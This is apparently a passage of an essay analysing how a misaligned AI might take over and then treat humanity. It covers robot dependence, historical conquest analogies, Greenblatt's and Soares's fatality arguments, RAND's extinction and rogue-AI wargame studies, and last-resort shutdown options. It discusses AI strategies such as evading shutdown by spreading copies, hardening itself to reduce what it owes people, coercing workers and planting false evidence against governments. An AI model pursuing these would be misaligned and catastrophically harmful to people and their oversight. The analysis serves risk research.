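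Lee's pessimism comes from watching simple robots spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where simple wheeled robots delivered lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but most people have still never encountered one of its robots. Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects a combination of repairs, the robots' need for human help, and thin profits.

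Replacing people in mines and power stations would be much harder for a robot than delivering lunch. Lee grants that humanoid robots can walk and even dance, but he doubts that their hands come close to human ones, which are full of touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies, as she believes self-driving cars were. If she is right, better AI would make existing bodies more useful. The interviewer, Clara Collier, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack even the sensors to record what a human hand feels. Others reply that robots can use different senses, as self-driving cars do when they supplement their cameras with radar and lasers.

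Lee also objects that robots are not durable enough, which a better hand would not fix. A prototype costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days, he says, whereas a human body can work for decades. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair. Cotra asked whether one could extrapolate the trend, as people do with solar panels, if the number of good robots were doubling every year. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably once production has started, but said that reliability does not improve predictably. Ten years ago, he said, the software in Waymo's self-driving cars handled 99 per cent of cases, and it was very hard to predict when it would handle 99.99 per cent.

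Lee expects most workplaces to buy a specialised machine that does nearly all of a job and hire a person for the rest. That remaining work adds up across an economy, because somebody has to be at the mine in Chile, up the telephone pole or in the crawl space where the cable runs. Cotra suggested that a large AI population might get by with millions of robots and only a few thousand people. Lee first guessed tens of millions of people, then said he didn't know whether it was millions or hundreds of millions. He thinks AI could run a whole society by directing people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, although he hopes nobody would accept this. If so, an AI that seized control at that stage would depend on people for at least a decade.

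### Unwritten knowledge and the profit in automating it

Lee also doubts that an AI could learn everything it needed from documents. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks, and thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong, and much of this knowledge is hard to write down.

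Cotra answered that companies will train AI on these workers' tasks because automating them is profitable. Cotra's second answer was that by then AI may also learn well enough to start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. This second answer is weaker for tasks where trial and error is slow, such as making chips. A wafer typically spends two or three months in the factory going through hundreds of steps, and a mistake at an early step may not show until the end.

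The first answer depends on how profitable automation would be. Collier thought a fully automated factory would be hugely profitable. Lee wasn't sure, because the owner would save several thousand salaries but might not get chips any faster. Cotra replied that the profit would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, and a shortage of trained workers makes it hard to build factories elsewhere. Lee accepted that firms will push for this automation, though he suspects that most routine work in chip factories is already automated and that the remaining workers are there because they know how to fix things.

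Collier pointed out that profit is a weaker guide to what will be automated further up the supply chain. A company may spend heavily to automate a chip factory while nobody automates the small firm that makes one of its valves. Cotra replies that general-purpose robots will eventually do such jobs without anyone designing a machine for each one, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. She also thinks very capable AI might bypass robots by directing people in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades.

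### What would change their minds

Lee and Cotra would both watch how many humanoid robots companies build and how well they work. Lee cares most about cost and ease of repair, and says that a rapid rise in numbers would suggest he was wrong even if the robots weren't very good. Cotra would look for better robotic hands and for general-purpose control software that handles unfamiliar situations better. If that software made no progress over the next few years, she would expect the robot route to take longer.

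Cotra and Lee disagree about what specialised robots would show. Cotra would count any machine that took over human work in the supply chain as progress. Lee would see rapid automation with few humanoids as a sign that people were keeping an essential role.

On present figures, robotics looks more like Lee's picture. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025 and now use 5 million, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. The federation puts the world average at 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees. Companies sold far fewer humanoids in 2025, about 7,000 for industrial and professional use. Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) quotes the federation's secretary general, who says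 that many of these did no productive work and that carmakers were trying them out a few at a time. The federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that most humanoids have specialised tasks and often need a person to steer them remotely.

The total may be somewhat higher. The federation leaves out consumer and military models, and Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* implies that manufacturers make about 17,000 humanoids a year. Both figures could soon be out of date. Bank of America expects manufacturers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. If the 2026 forecast proves roughly right, Lee will have some of the evidence he asked for. Many buyers in 2025 wanted humanoids to generate training data. Those purchases could matter more than one would expect from the sales figures, because according to the research note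 on robotics, the main shortage in teaching robots to handle objects is data, not computing power.

Cotra would most like to see a count of the people each stage of the AI supply chain needs and how fast that number is falling. Staffing is easy to see at some stages. In a modern chip factory, overhead carriers already move wafers between machines, yet TSMC still employs more than 80,000 people. A large solar farm can run with a handful of staff, while a nuclear power station usually needs several hundred. But nobody can add up such examples to get a total. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees.

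### Starting from a single chip

Cotra and Lee mostly discuss an AI with a working economy around it. In an online dispute about fast takeover, two people argued over how little an AI could start from without one. One imagined that everyone had died, leaving an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann running on one chip, with a solar panel and two robots that it controlled remotely. The robots would scavenge chips and panels from houses and data centres, and each set would run another copy of the AI. The robots would also build more robots from scrap and repair one another. Chips and panels can last for decades, so the AIs would have plenty of time to work out how to make new ones. They could use electron-beam machines, which draw the patterns on chips far more slowly than the machines manufacturers use now but are much easier to build. A human company would go bankrupt making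 chips this slowly, but the AIs could fill whole warehouses with the machines.

The other participant, a sceptic, argued that the power grid would collapse within days and that robots and chips would stop working within weeks or months. An AI that had not automated the economy beforehand would also have little compute and few easily mined resources left, so the sceptic thought it would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could keep producing robots. After noticing that the imagined AI didn't use the grid, the sceptic conceded that it could rebuild the supply chains, though slowly and painfully.

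That concession depends on how much hardware the AI needs. Running a chip like the H100 at 1.4 kilowatts would take some batteries and about twenty ordinary solar panels, each averaging perhaps 70 watts over day and night. The world has more than enough panels, but robots would have to take them down, move them and rewire them. The sceptic also expected the first really dangerous AI to need far more than one chip per copy. If each copy needed a hundred, two robots would have to collect about 2,000 panels before they could run a second copy to help them.

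An AI could spend decades rebuilding only if nobody was left to interfere. The sceptic's better argument, which applies if most people survived the takeover, was that overpowering humanity would disrupt trade so badly that the industries an AI needed would stop. The solar panels don't solve that problem. Iraq is a partial comparison. Looting and sabotage crippled the country's power stations in 2003, and although they briefly regained their pre-war output that October, shortages lasted for years. The occupiers could bring in engineers and spare parts from countries that were still at peace, but an AI that had disrupted every industrial country at once would have nowhere else to get them.

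The participant who was more optimistic about the AI's chances also thought that an AI could get people to do what it wanted by hiring, bribing, tricking or threatening them. This would help it keep the factories open, but it would then depend on people again.

### From a million robots to a billion

Suppose an AI seizes control when it has 1 million capable robots and needs 1 billion, roughly one for every three or four people now working. The number of robots would have to double about ten times (2^10 = 1,024). The AI would depend on people for about ten years if the number doubled every year, or about two and a half years if it doubled every three months.

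Davidson and Hadshar argue in *The industrial explosion* that fully autonomous factories using present physical technology could reproduce themselves about once a year. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses data on American industry to estimate a similar doubling time for a fully automated economy. Present growth is much slower, as the table shows.

| Time to double | Basis | Years from 1 million to 1 billion |
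|---|---|---|
| 3 months | an assumption, faster than any of the estimates | 2.5 |
| 1 year | Davidson and Hadshar; Binder | 10 |
| about 3 years | average growth of robot production now, from Epoch AI | 30 |
| just under 7 years | industrial robots in use, from the International Federation of Robotics | almost 70 |

The two estimates of a year assume that automation is already complete, so they describe growth after an AI stops depending on people better than growth before then. While people still do the manual work, Davidson and Hadshar expect AI direction to raise physical output about tenfold, by roughly doubling what each worker produces, tripling output again through better-run firms and doubling the number of manual workers. An AI that followed this path would at first want more human labour than the economy uses now. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra also expects AI systems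 to use human labour to build their first robots. She thinks machines might then be able to do everything needed to make more machines within a year or two.

The table also assumes that robots never wear out. Lee's question about repairs matters as much as his question about hands, because failures slow the fleet's growth. If the factories build as many robots each year as there were at the start of the year, but a third of the existing ones fail, the fleet grows by only two-thirds a year, and reaching a billion takes about thirteen and a half years instead of ten. If all the existing robots fail within a year, the fleet never grows.

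A part that only people can make could lengthen the period much further. Humanoids need high-precision reducers, the gears that let a fast motor move a joint slowly and accurately. Epoch AI estimates that the present supply would allow about 500,000 humanoids a year, though it expects the limit to rise. In the example, the AI needs a million new robots in the first year and about 500 million in the last, which is more than five times the number of motor vehicles the world now makes in a year. If the supply of reducers started at enough for 500,000 robots a year and doubled every three years, the fleet would take about 27 years to reach a billion, however quickly machines did everything else. An AI would have good reason to automate the production of reducers first, but a shortage of some other part might then limit how many robots it could build.

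The target could also be much too high. An AI doesn't need restaurants or schools, so it could abandon much of the economy. If 50 million robots were enough, a starting stock of one million would have to double fewer than six times. But until the last of those robots was working, the AI would still need some people, and those people would need farmers, doctors and somebody to look after their children. It would therefore have to keep more people alive than the ones whose work it used directly.

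The number of people an AI depended on would probably shrink well before it could do without people entirely. Cotra thinks the change from millions of essential workers to thousands or hundreds matters a great deal, because an AI might then need only a small group of coerced people or willing defectors. The last people it needed would probably be specialists it could not easily replace if they died, ran away or refused to work.

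## Whether an AI indifferent to obedience would skip pacification

An AI that could run its own mines and power stations might seem to have no reason to rule anyone. The case for expecting it to skip the second phase of conquest is short:

1. Conquerors pacify a population because they want its labour, taxes or allegiance.
2. A misaligned AI would want none of these.
3. A misaligned AI that had seized the capital would therefore skip pacification.

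The claim about conquerors leaves out two of their reasons for pacifying a population, to prevent revolt and to keep people from helping a rival. An AI that wanted nothing from the population could still have both reasons.

The claim about AI is more plausible, but it holds only for some AIs and only some of the time. During the period of dependence, which could last from a few years to several decades, an AI would want labour as much as any viceroy did. It might also want something like allegiance. Developers train AI systems partly on people's ratings of their answers, so a misaligned system could end up with a strong desire for approval. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt mentions an AI that rewires everyone's brain to make them approve of it. He thinks this unlikely, but such an AI would pacify people more thoroughly than any emperor has,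 because their approval would be its goal.

### Not valuing obedience, not needing it and not fearing its absence

A ruler who is indifferent to obedience may not value it for its own sake but still need it as a means to something else, or be in danger without it. The skipping argument shows at most that an AI wouldn't value obedience and would one day stop needing it. It assumes that disobedience would be harmless.

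| Values obedience for itself | Needs it as a means | In danger without it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | A Ming emperor who wanted tribute missions from distant kings and often sent them home with more valuable gifts |
| No | Yes | No | A farmer who has to break in a horse before it will pull his plough |
| No | Yes | Yes | Germany in occupied Denmark, which wanted food and feared sabotage |
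| No | No | Yes | A builder whose timber termites can eat |
| No | No | No | The same builder, using steel and concrete |

A builder gets no work from termites and doesn't care what they do elsewhere, but they can eat his beams. So he treats the timber, lays a barrier under the foundations, poisons any nest near the house, and inspects the house every few years for as long as it stands. If he builds in steel and concrete instead, he can forget about termites. This doesn't make the termites any safer, because he may pour the concrete over their nest.

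An AI could try to reach the same position by putting its chips and power supply where nobody could damage them. But people, unlike termites, can bargain and can build another AI.

### A war over land

In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, the historian Patrick Wolfe (2006) distinguishes settler colonies, where the newcomers want land, from colonies that live off native labour, as Spanish Peru did. He illustrates the difference by comparing how Americans classified Black people and Native Americans. Slaveholders profited from every child of an enslaved mother, and Americans came to count anyone with African ancestry as Black. Native Americans stood between settlers and the land, so officials often classified them by their fraction of native ancestry, which shrank with each mixed marriage. Wolfe calls the settlers' tendency to eliminate native peoples a logic of elimination.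 It has often led to genocide, but he distinguishes the two because settlers can also eliminate a people by moving them away or absorbing them.

An AI that wanted sites and energy would resemble these settlers more than it resembled Cortés. In Tasmania, for example, colonists had little use for native labour because they had convicts to work their farms. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Violent dispossession in Tasmania*, up to 15,000 people lived there in nine nations in 1788. Disease and violence had cut their number to under 2,000 by 1818. By 1830 there were about 23,500 colonists, who had put nearly a million sheep on the best hunting grounds. The nine nations had no common ruler or capital, so the British had nothing to seize in a quick first phase.

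The survivors fought back, and became more dangerous to the colonists after most of their people had died. Green Left's *Tasmania's Black War* reports that Aboriginal attacks rose from 20 in 1824 to 259 in 1830, and that the attackers killed 223 colonists and wounded 226. Honest History's *The Black War*, a notice of a book by the historian Nicholas Clements, puts the dead from 1825 to 1831 at close to 200 British and 1,000 Aboriginal people. Lieutenant-Governor George Arthur declared martial law in 1828. Another historian writes in the University of Newcastle's *Noted works* (2014) that most of the Aboriginal dead had died before then, but that more colonists died under martial law than before it.

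In October 1830 Arthur sent about 2,200 men, a tenth of the colonial population, across the island in a human chain to drive the remaining Aboriginal people onto a peninsula. The men reported capturing two people. Most of the survivors surrendered over the next few years, after George Augustus Robinson, a government agent, travelled the island with Aboriginal guides to negotiate with them. The colony sent around 200 of them to Flinders Island, where many died from the conditions.

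The colonists had little use for native labour, but they still could not skip the second phase. They fought for years to make people leave instead of making them obey, and by the mid-1830s they could safely ignore Aboriginal resistance because they had removed almost everyone who might have resisted. The comparison with an AI is imperfect, because the colonists were not wholly indifferent to the people they displaced. White men outnumbered white women six to one, and according to Green Left, frontiersmen's sexual violence against Aboriginal women and children was probably the main immediate trigger of the war. The colonists also lived in scattered huts that a war party could burn, and an AI might leave nothing so exposed.

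### Ignoring, confining or paying people

An AI could ignore people who couldn't hurt it and had nothing it wanted, but few people would fit that description soon after a takeover. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that an AI that wants to preserve itself has to find a way to avoid being switched off, so it can't ignore anyone able to switch it off. It could spread copies of itself over many machines until no single switch could shut it down. But people with chips and skilled engineers could still build a competitor, so the AI would probably take away their chips before ignoring them.

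Confinement would keep people alive and out of the way, but somebody would have to guard them. Greenblatt imagines people living in a shelter while industry destroys the environment outside. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?*, a 2023 essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks an advanced AI society could give every person several AI police that together use far less energy than the person's own body.

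That is far from true of today's hardware. A human body runs on about 100 watts, while a chip like Nvidia's H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts with its cooling, so even one chip per prisoner would use about fourteen times as much energy as the prisoner. The commenter was thinking of much later technology. A brain needs only about 20 watts, so five guards as efficient as brains would use about as much energy as the person they were watching. An AI that took power early would have to guard people less closely, but it could concentrate on the few who could build a rival.

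Paying people is an option as long as they have something to sell. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned, greedy superintelligence that is stronger than humanity and has to choose between trading with people and stealing from them. It trades if people can credibly punish theft. If they can't punish it but can move to a rival AI's territory, it takes only some of what they make, since they would leave if it took more. If they can neither punish it nor leave, a patient AI may still pay in advance for goods it could steal, because people who expect to be robbed have little reason to produce anything. Humanity is worse off in each case than in the one before, and all three cases assume that people make something the AI wants.

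People who produced nothing might still receive a share for keeping the peace. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses John Nash's theory of bargaining, in which each side's share depends on what it would have if the talks failed, and that depends partly on what the sides can do to each other. Suppose an AI and humanity are dividing something worth 100. Without a deal, the AI would have 60, people would have 20, and sabotage and reprisals would waste the other 20. If they agree and split that 20 evenly, the AI gets 70 and people get 30. Now suppose the AI protects its equipment so well that it would have 78 without a deal. Conflict would then waste only 2, so an even split gives people 21, and their gain from keeping the peace falls from 10 to 1.

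An AI could therefore reduce what it owed people by making itself harder to hurt, and it would have good reason to do so. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly predicts that a self-preserving AI will keep a deal only until it can take over.

### Why an indifferent AI might kill people

Soares argues that an AI's complete indifference to humanity and all other sentient life would not protect people from it. The AI would want energy, and living things contain energy. Soares imagines a critic suggesting that it could mine asteroids instead, and replies that it could do both. Even if it never touched the biosphere, it might enclose the sun to collect its light, and the Earth would freeze.

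Soares says, from memory, that burning every living thing on a patch of ground would yield only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight falling there. An AI that could collect sunlight for billions of years would gain little from that. His other argument is better. People who have just built one superintelligence can build another, which might be a real threat to the first. The AI would then be pacifying people for its own safety by exterminating them, which Soares thinks would be easier than setting up surveillance good enough to stop them while they tried to evade it.

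He also expects trade to end. People keep cows because nobody can yet turn a cow's matter into something more useful than a cow, and the number of horses fell sharply after cars arrived. A sufficiently capable AI could build better trading partners than humans. People keep the remaining horses mostly because they like them, and Soares thinks that making an AI like people, even slightly, is almost as hard as aligning it fully.

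Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied in the comments. He thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but put the chance nearer to 50 per cent than 99. By his estimate, killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even a tiny preference for or against human survival would decide whether it did so. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting landscapes they will never visit or honouring gods they don't believe in. He expected deaths to come more often from wars between AIs, where a lead of a few days could decide who won, or from a weak AI that couldn't make itself safe in any other way.

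Soares agreed with parts of this. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he suspected that it would then build the thing it preferred and discard the originals. He also expected one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, so he didn't foresee drawn-out wars over resources.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50 per cent of the people then alive would die in expectation, with about a 25 per cent chance of extinction, meaning that the takeover led to everyone's death within 300 years. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He considers three causes of death.

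| Cause of death | Chance or share of deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die; about 30% die in expectation | 15% |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts, if industry has not caused extinction | about 25% die in expectation | 5% |
| An AI that actively wants to kill people, or to change them beyond recognition | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |

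Industrial expansion would kill people as a by-product, for instance if the waste heat boiled the oceans. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of its long-run resources. He gives an 85 per cent chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to spare people, either because it cared or because some other civilisation that cared would reward it. He gives a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, because the AI was impatient, was racing other AIs or never got around to it. Multiplying 85 per cent by 80 per cent gives a chance of about 70 per cent that the motive exists and is enough. That leaves about 30 per cent, which small adjustments for AIs that care a lot or don't want to expand quickly reduce to the 25 per cent in the table.

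The three chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. If the risks are independent, they combine to about 22 per cent, but the inputs are too rough for the difference to matter. He estimates that in the other 75 per cent of cases about 35 per cent of people would die, which adds 26 points and brings the total to about 50 per cent.

Only deaths from the takeover itself count as part of pacification. An AI might kill people to win, or afterwards because they still posed a slight threat, and Greenblatt expects more such deaths if the AI is weak. He also notes that an AI might hold back because it wants to keep human allies during a transition. An AI that skipped pacification entirely could still cause deaths through industrial expansion, without trying to win or remove a threat. In Greenblatt's figures, this expansion accounts for more of the danger than the fighting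 does.

The result depends heavily on the 85 per cent estimate. A commenter on the notes put it at no more than 10 to 15 per cent for an AI that cared even a little. With that figure, the chance that a slight motive exists and works falls from about 70 per cent to about 10 per cent, and most takeovers end in mass death.

Another reader, in the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, objected that an AI that cared slightly about people might still not spare them, because even a billionth of everything it could reach might be a whole galaxy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of his fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt answered that he meant an AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for people, not one with a preference too faint for it to give up anything. He thinks such willingness is fairly natural,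 since even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He accepts that an AI that cared only about how matter ended up arranged would not spare anyone.

This reply makes his position consistent, but it leaves the 85 per cent figure with less support. An AI trained on human writing would plausibly have some preference about humans, but nobody has much evidence about whether it would give anything up to satisfy that preference.

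Another reader gave a higher estimate, putting expected deaths at around 89 per cent if an AI took over. He expects either few deaths or nearly total ones, because people would resist if the oceans were boiling, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He compares this with fatal plane crashes, about half of which kill everyone on board, while few kill around half. Plane crashes are weak evidence about AI, but his point about resistance is a good one. An AI that skipped pacification because people were harmless could make them desperate enough to be dangerous again, if they still had the means to act. Tasmania fits his expectation fairly well, since he counts the survival of a small, confined remnant as a near-total outcome.

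All these figures assume that a takeover has happened. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown.

### How hard extinction would be

In 2025 a team at RAND studied whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried to. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and spread out. They tried to refute this by examining nuclear war, engineered pandemics and deliberate heating of the climate.

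They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Some people would survive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and isolated communities would shut themselves off. The team could not rule out extinction through disease, but an AI would have to hunt down the survivors. They thought deliberate heating could make the Earth uninhabitable, though it was unclear what AI would contribute.

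The team concluded that an AI would need to have human extinction as its goal, control the necessary physical systems, be able to persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and be able to keep running without human maintainers. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's judgement that, if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down." This supports the view that an AI would have to keep people alive while it depended on them, whatever it thought of them.

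The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that conquerors seldom win by killing everybody. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the country surrendered. The organisation adds that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

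The Dutch example is weaker evidence than the Observatory suggests. The army had been fighting for four days before the bombing and had lost some 2,000 men. Most people also seemed likely to survive under German rule if the country surrendered, yet hundreds of thousands still joined strikes against the occupiers in 1941 and 1943. People who believed an AI would kill them whatever they did would have much less reason to surrender.

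The point about order still holds, and it changes how RAND's list applies. An AI that already held effectively all power would have nobody to hide from. It also wouldn't need to aim for extinction to cause it, if Greenblatt is right about industrial expansion. Vermeer writes that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, but the team was considering an AI working in secret among functioning governments. After a takeover, the main remaining obstacle on the list would be the AI's need for people to maintain it.

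### When the second phase would disappear, shrink or change form

An AI could skip pacification only if it didn't value obedience, was self-sufficient and had nothing to fear from people, including any new AI they might build. It could reach that position before seizing anything if it were willing to wait and no rival forced it to act sooner. If it seized power earlier, it would first have to make people harmless, for example by taking and keeping control of chip factories and large data centres. That would also be a form of pacification, though most people might never encounter a guard.

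Pacification would be a smaller task if the AI needed to control only a few people. Afonso de Albuquerque held ports and left the hinterland alone. An AI might similarly control the staff of the factories and power stations it needed, along with the engineers who could build a competitor, and largely ignore everyone else. Those people would keep much of their freedom for a time, but they would have no protection if the AI later wanted the land they lived on.

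If an AI needs nothing from people but is still in danger from them, pacification takes a different form, as it did in Tasmania. The AI would aim to disarm, confine, buy off or kill people, and it would lack the conqueror's usual reason for restraint. Spanish officials in Peru had some interest in keeping Andeans alive because they needed them to pay tribute and mine silver.

One AI could go through several of these situations in turn. If it seized control early, it would have to govern people until it became self-sufficient and then decide what to do with them. People who could still damage its equipment at that point could use that ability to bargain, but it would also give the AI a reason to strike first. Which mattered more would depend on whether the AI would lose less by removing that ability than by making peace.

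## Human resistance after an AI holds the networks

On 13 March 1920, rebel troops marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, as chancellor. The elected government fled, and the parties and trade unions that supported it called a general strike. Berlin soon had no trams and very little gas or electricity. Many officials ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days. Kapp occupied the capital, but he could do almost nothing with it because too few people would work for him.

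An AI that controlled the networks and key systems could face a strike like this while it still depended on people. People could also cut off its power and cooling, keep things running locally without orders from above, communicate in ways it could not read or block, and use machines it did not control.

### Withholding work

The American political scientist Gene Sharp built a general theory on cases like Kapp's. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), he argues that rulers have no power of their own and depend on other people for six things: labour, skills, material resources, habits of obedience, acceptance of their authority and the ability to punish. Even punishment needs cooperation, because police and soldiers have to carry it out. If enough people refuse to cooperate, and keep refusing when punished, the ruler loses his power.

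Strikers can succeed only if the ruler soon needs the work they have stopped doing, they have enough food and money to outlast him, and each believes the others will stay out. A ruler can defeat them by replacing them or by waiting until they are hungry. In January 1923, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal district, to collect overdue reparations. Miners and railwaymen refused to work for them, and the German government printed money to support the strikers. The occupiers expelled more than 100,000 people from the region and brought in their own railwaymen to move the coal. By September the German currency was worthless, and the government called off the resistance.

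An AI that controlled payments could stop paying strikers on the first day. Replacing them would be harder, because it could not bring in railway workers from a country it had not also taken over. How long people could hold out might depend on how much food was within walking distance. Strikers at power stations and waterworks would also be cutting off electricity and water to their own families.

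### Cutting power and cooling

A few people can cut off a data centre's electricity, whereas a strike needs thousands. Chips running at full load also overheat within minutes if the cooling fails. Most large data centres depend on the public grid or on delivered fuel. The people best placed to act already work at the data centres or at the companies that supply them.

People trying to cut the AI's power would have to know which sites mattered and reach them before guards did. Backup generators could keep a site running for a day or more, and an AI with copies at many sites could lose several and continue. If it also ran on ordinary office computers, people could not cut its power without cutting their own. They would therefore have to choose carefully what to turn off, and officials who have practised making that choice found that they lacked the information they needed.

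### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each run took about two hours. The players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the American president in a crisis. Of the 50 players across the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials, including seven who had held senior posts, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The fourth run had only officials, while the third had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior.

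In the first of two turns, unknown attackers have struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems for water and power. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. In the second turn, a week later, the attackers turn out to be AI agents that nobody controls. They have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They make no demands, and nobody knows what they want.

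In every run, the players' response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as against Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. A rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it in the same week, so a wrong guess in the first turn could ruin the response in the second. An AI trying to gain time might therefore benefit more from planting false evidence against a government than from defeating one.

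Some measures seemed sensible whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications, isolating suspect data centres and preparing to disable dangerous robots. But the players did not know which machines were in use across the country, which were most vulnerable, or whether anyone could coordinate a shutdown. The government would have to work with the companies that made and ran the machines, some of them foreign companies. Some players wanted a physical switch in each machine, because an intruder might already control a software switch. Players in two runs raised concerns about security and civil rights if such switches became widespread.

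The players also found that nobody had written the plans they needed. Smith and colleagues report on RAND's page for the exercise that many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once a rogue AI had spread so far. Players in one run said the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks they were counting on to organise a response. Players in two runs argued, without settling the question, about whether to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Some favoured a kind of civil defence, but others feared that crowds would smash equipment the country needed to recover.

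The exercise is fairly good evidence of what experienced people would find missing in such a crisis, but it provides little evidence of how an AI would behave, because the designers decided what the AI could do and the players had only two hours.

The exercise casts the AI as the insurgent. The president, the ministries and the army are still in place, while the AI hides among millions of machines as guerrillas hide among villagers. The government therefore has to do the pacifying, which requires telling compromised machines from healthy ones. Shutting everything down would indiscriminately punish its own citizens.

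The reversal shows that the side holding the capital can have the harder task. A government needs the grid and the factories to keep hundreds of millions of people alive, but an insurgent AI needs only enough of that infrastructure to keep itself running. After a takeover, people would be the scattered side, and the AI would have to guard whatever it depended on. People would have some of the insurgent's advantages, but only while they could still damage something the AI needed. The exercise doesn't test that situation, because in both turns the committee can still meet and someone still expects its orders to reach those who carry them out.

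### Stopping an AI everywhere at once

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three last resorts that the United States might be able to use alone, quickly and worldwide. He assumes an AI that has spread around the world, threatens people on a large scale and can keep running without human maintainers, so a strike by those maintainers would not stop it.

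The most destructive of the three is to explode nuclear weapons in space, producing electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. A windowless building with metal siding, which roughly describes many data centres, reduces the pulse to about a tenth of its strength, so the attack might cripple the electricity grid but leave many of the chips intact. Nobody could be sure of the effect without trying it, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and retaliate.

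Shutting down the internet would do less physical harm, but Vermeer doubts that anyone could do it completely. He considers three approaches:

- *Stop the large network companies from directing traffic to one another.* This would require control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably outside the United States.
- *Disable the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses.* Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine of them based in the United States. But other computers keep copies, so most lookups would work for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
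- *Disconnect cables and the buildings where networks meet.* There are more than 1,000 such buildings and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 or 20 most important buildings and some groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but the rest could travel over private links and satellites.

Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove it, without the internet to help them organise the search. They would also have lost much of what they use to run payments, factories and emergency services.

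The third option is to fight the AI with specialised AI. One type, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself from computer to computer and use up processing power the rogue AI would otherwise use. Another, hunter/killer AI, would find the rogue and delete it. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though they are still speculative. Restricting them enough to keep them safe might make them lose to an unrestricted opponent, but without those restrictions they might go rogue themselves. Their main advantage would be compute, because their makers could give them whole data centres while the rogue had to steal capacity one machine at a time. They would lose that advantage if the rogue AI already controlled the data centres.

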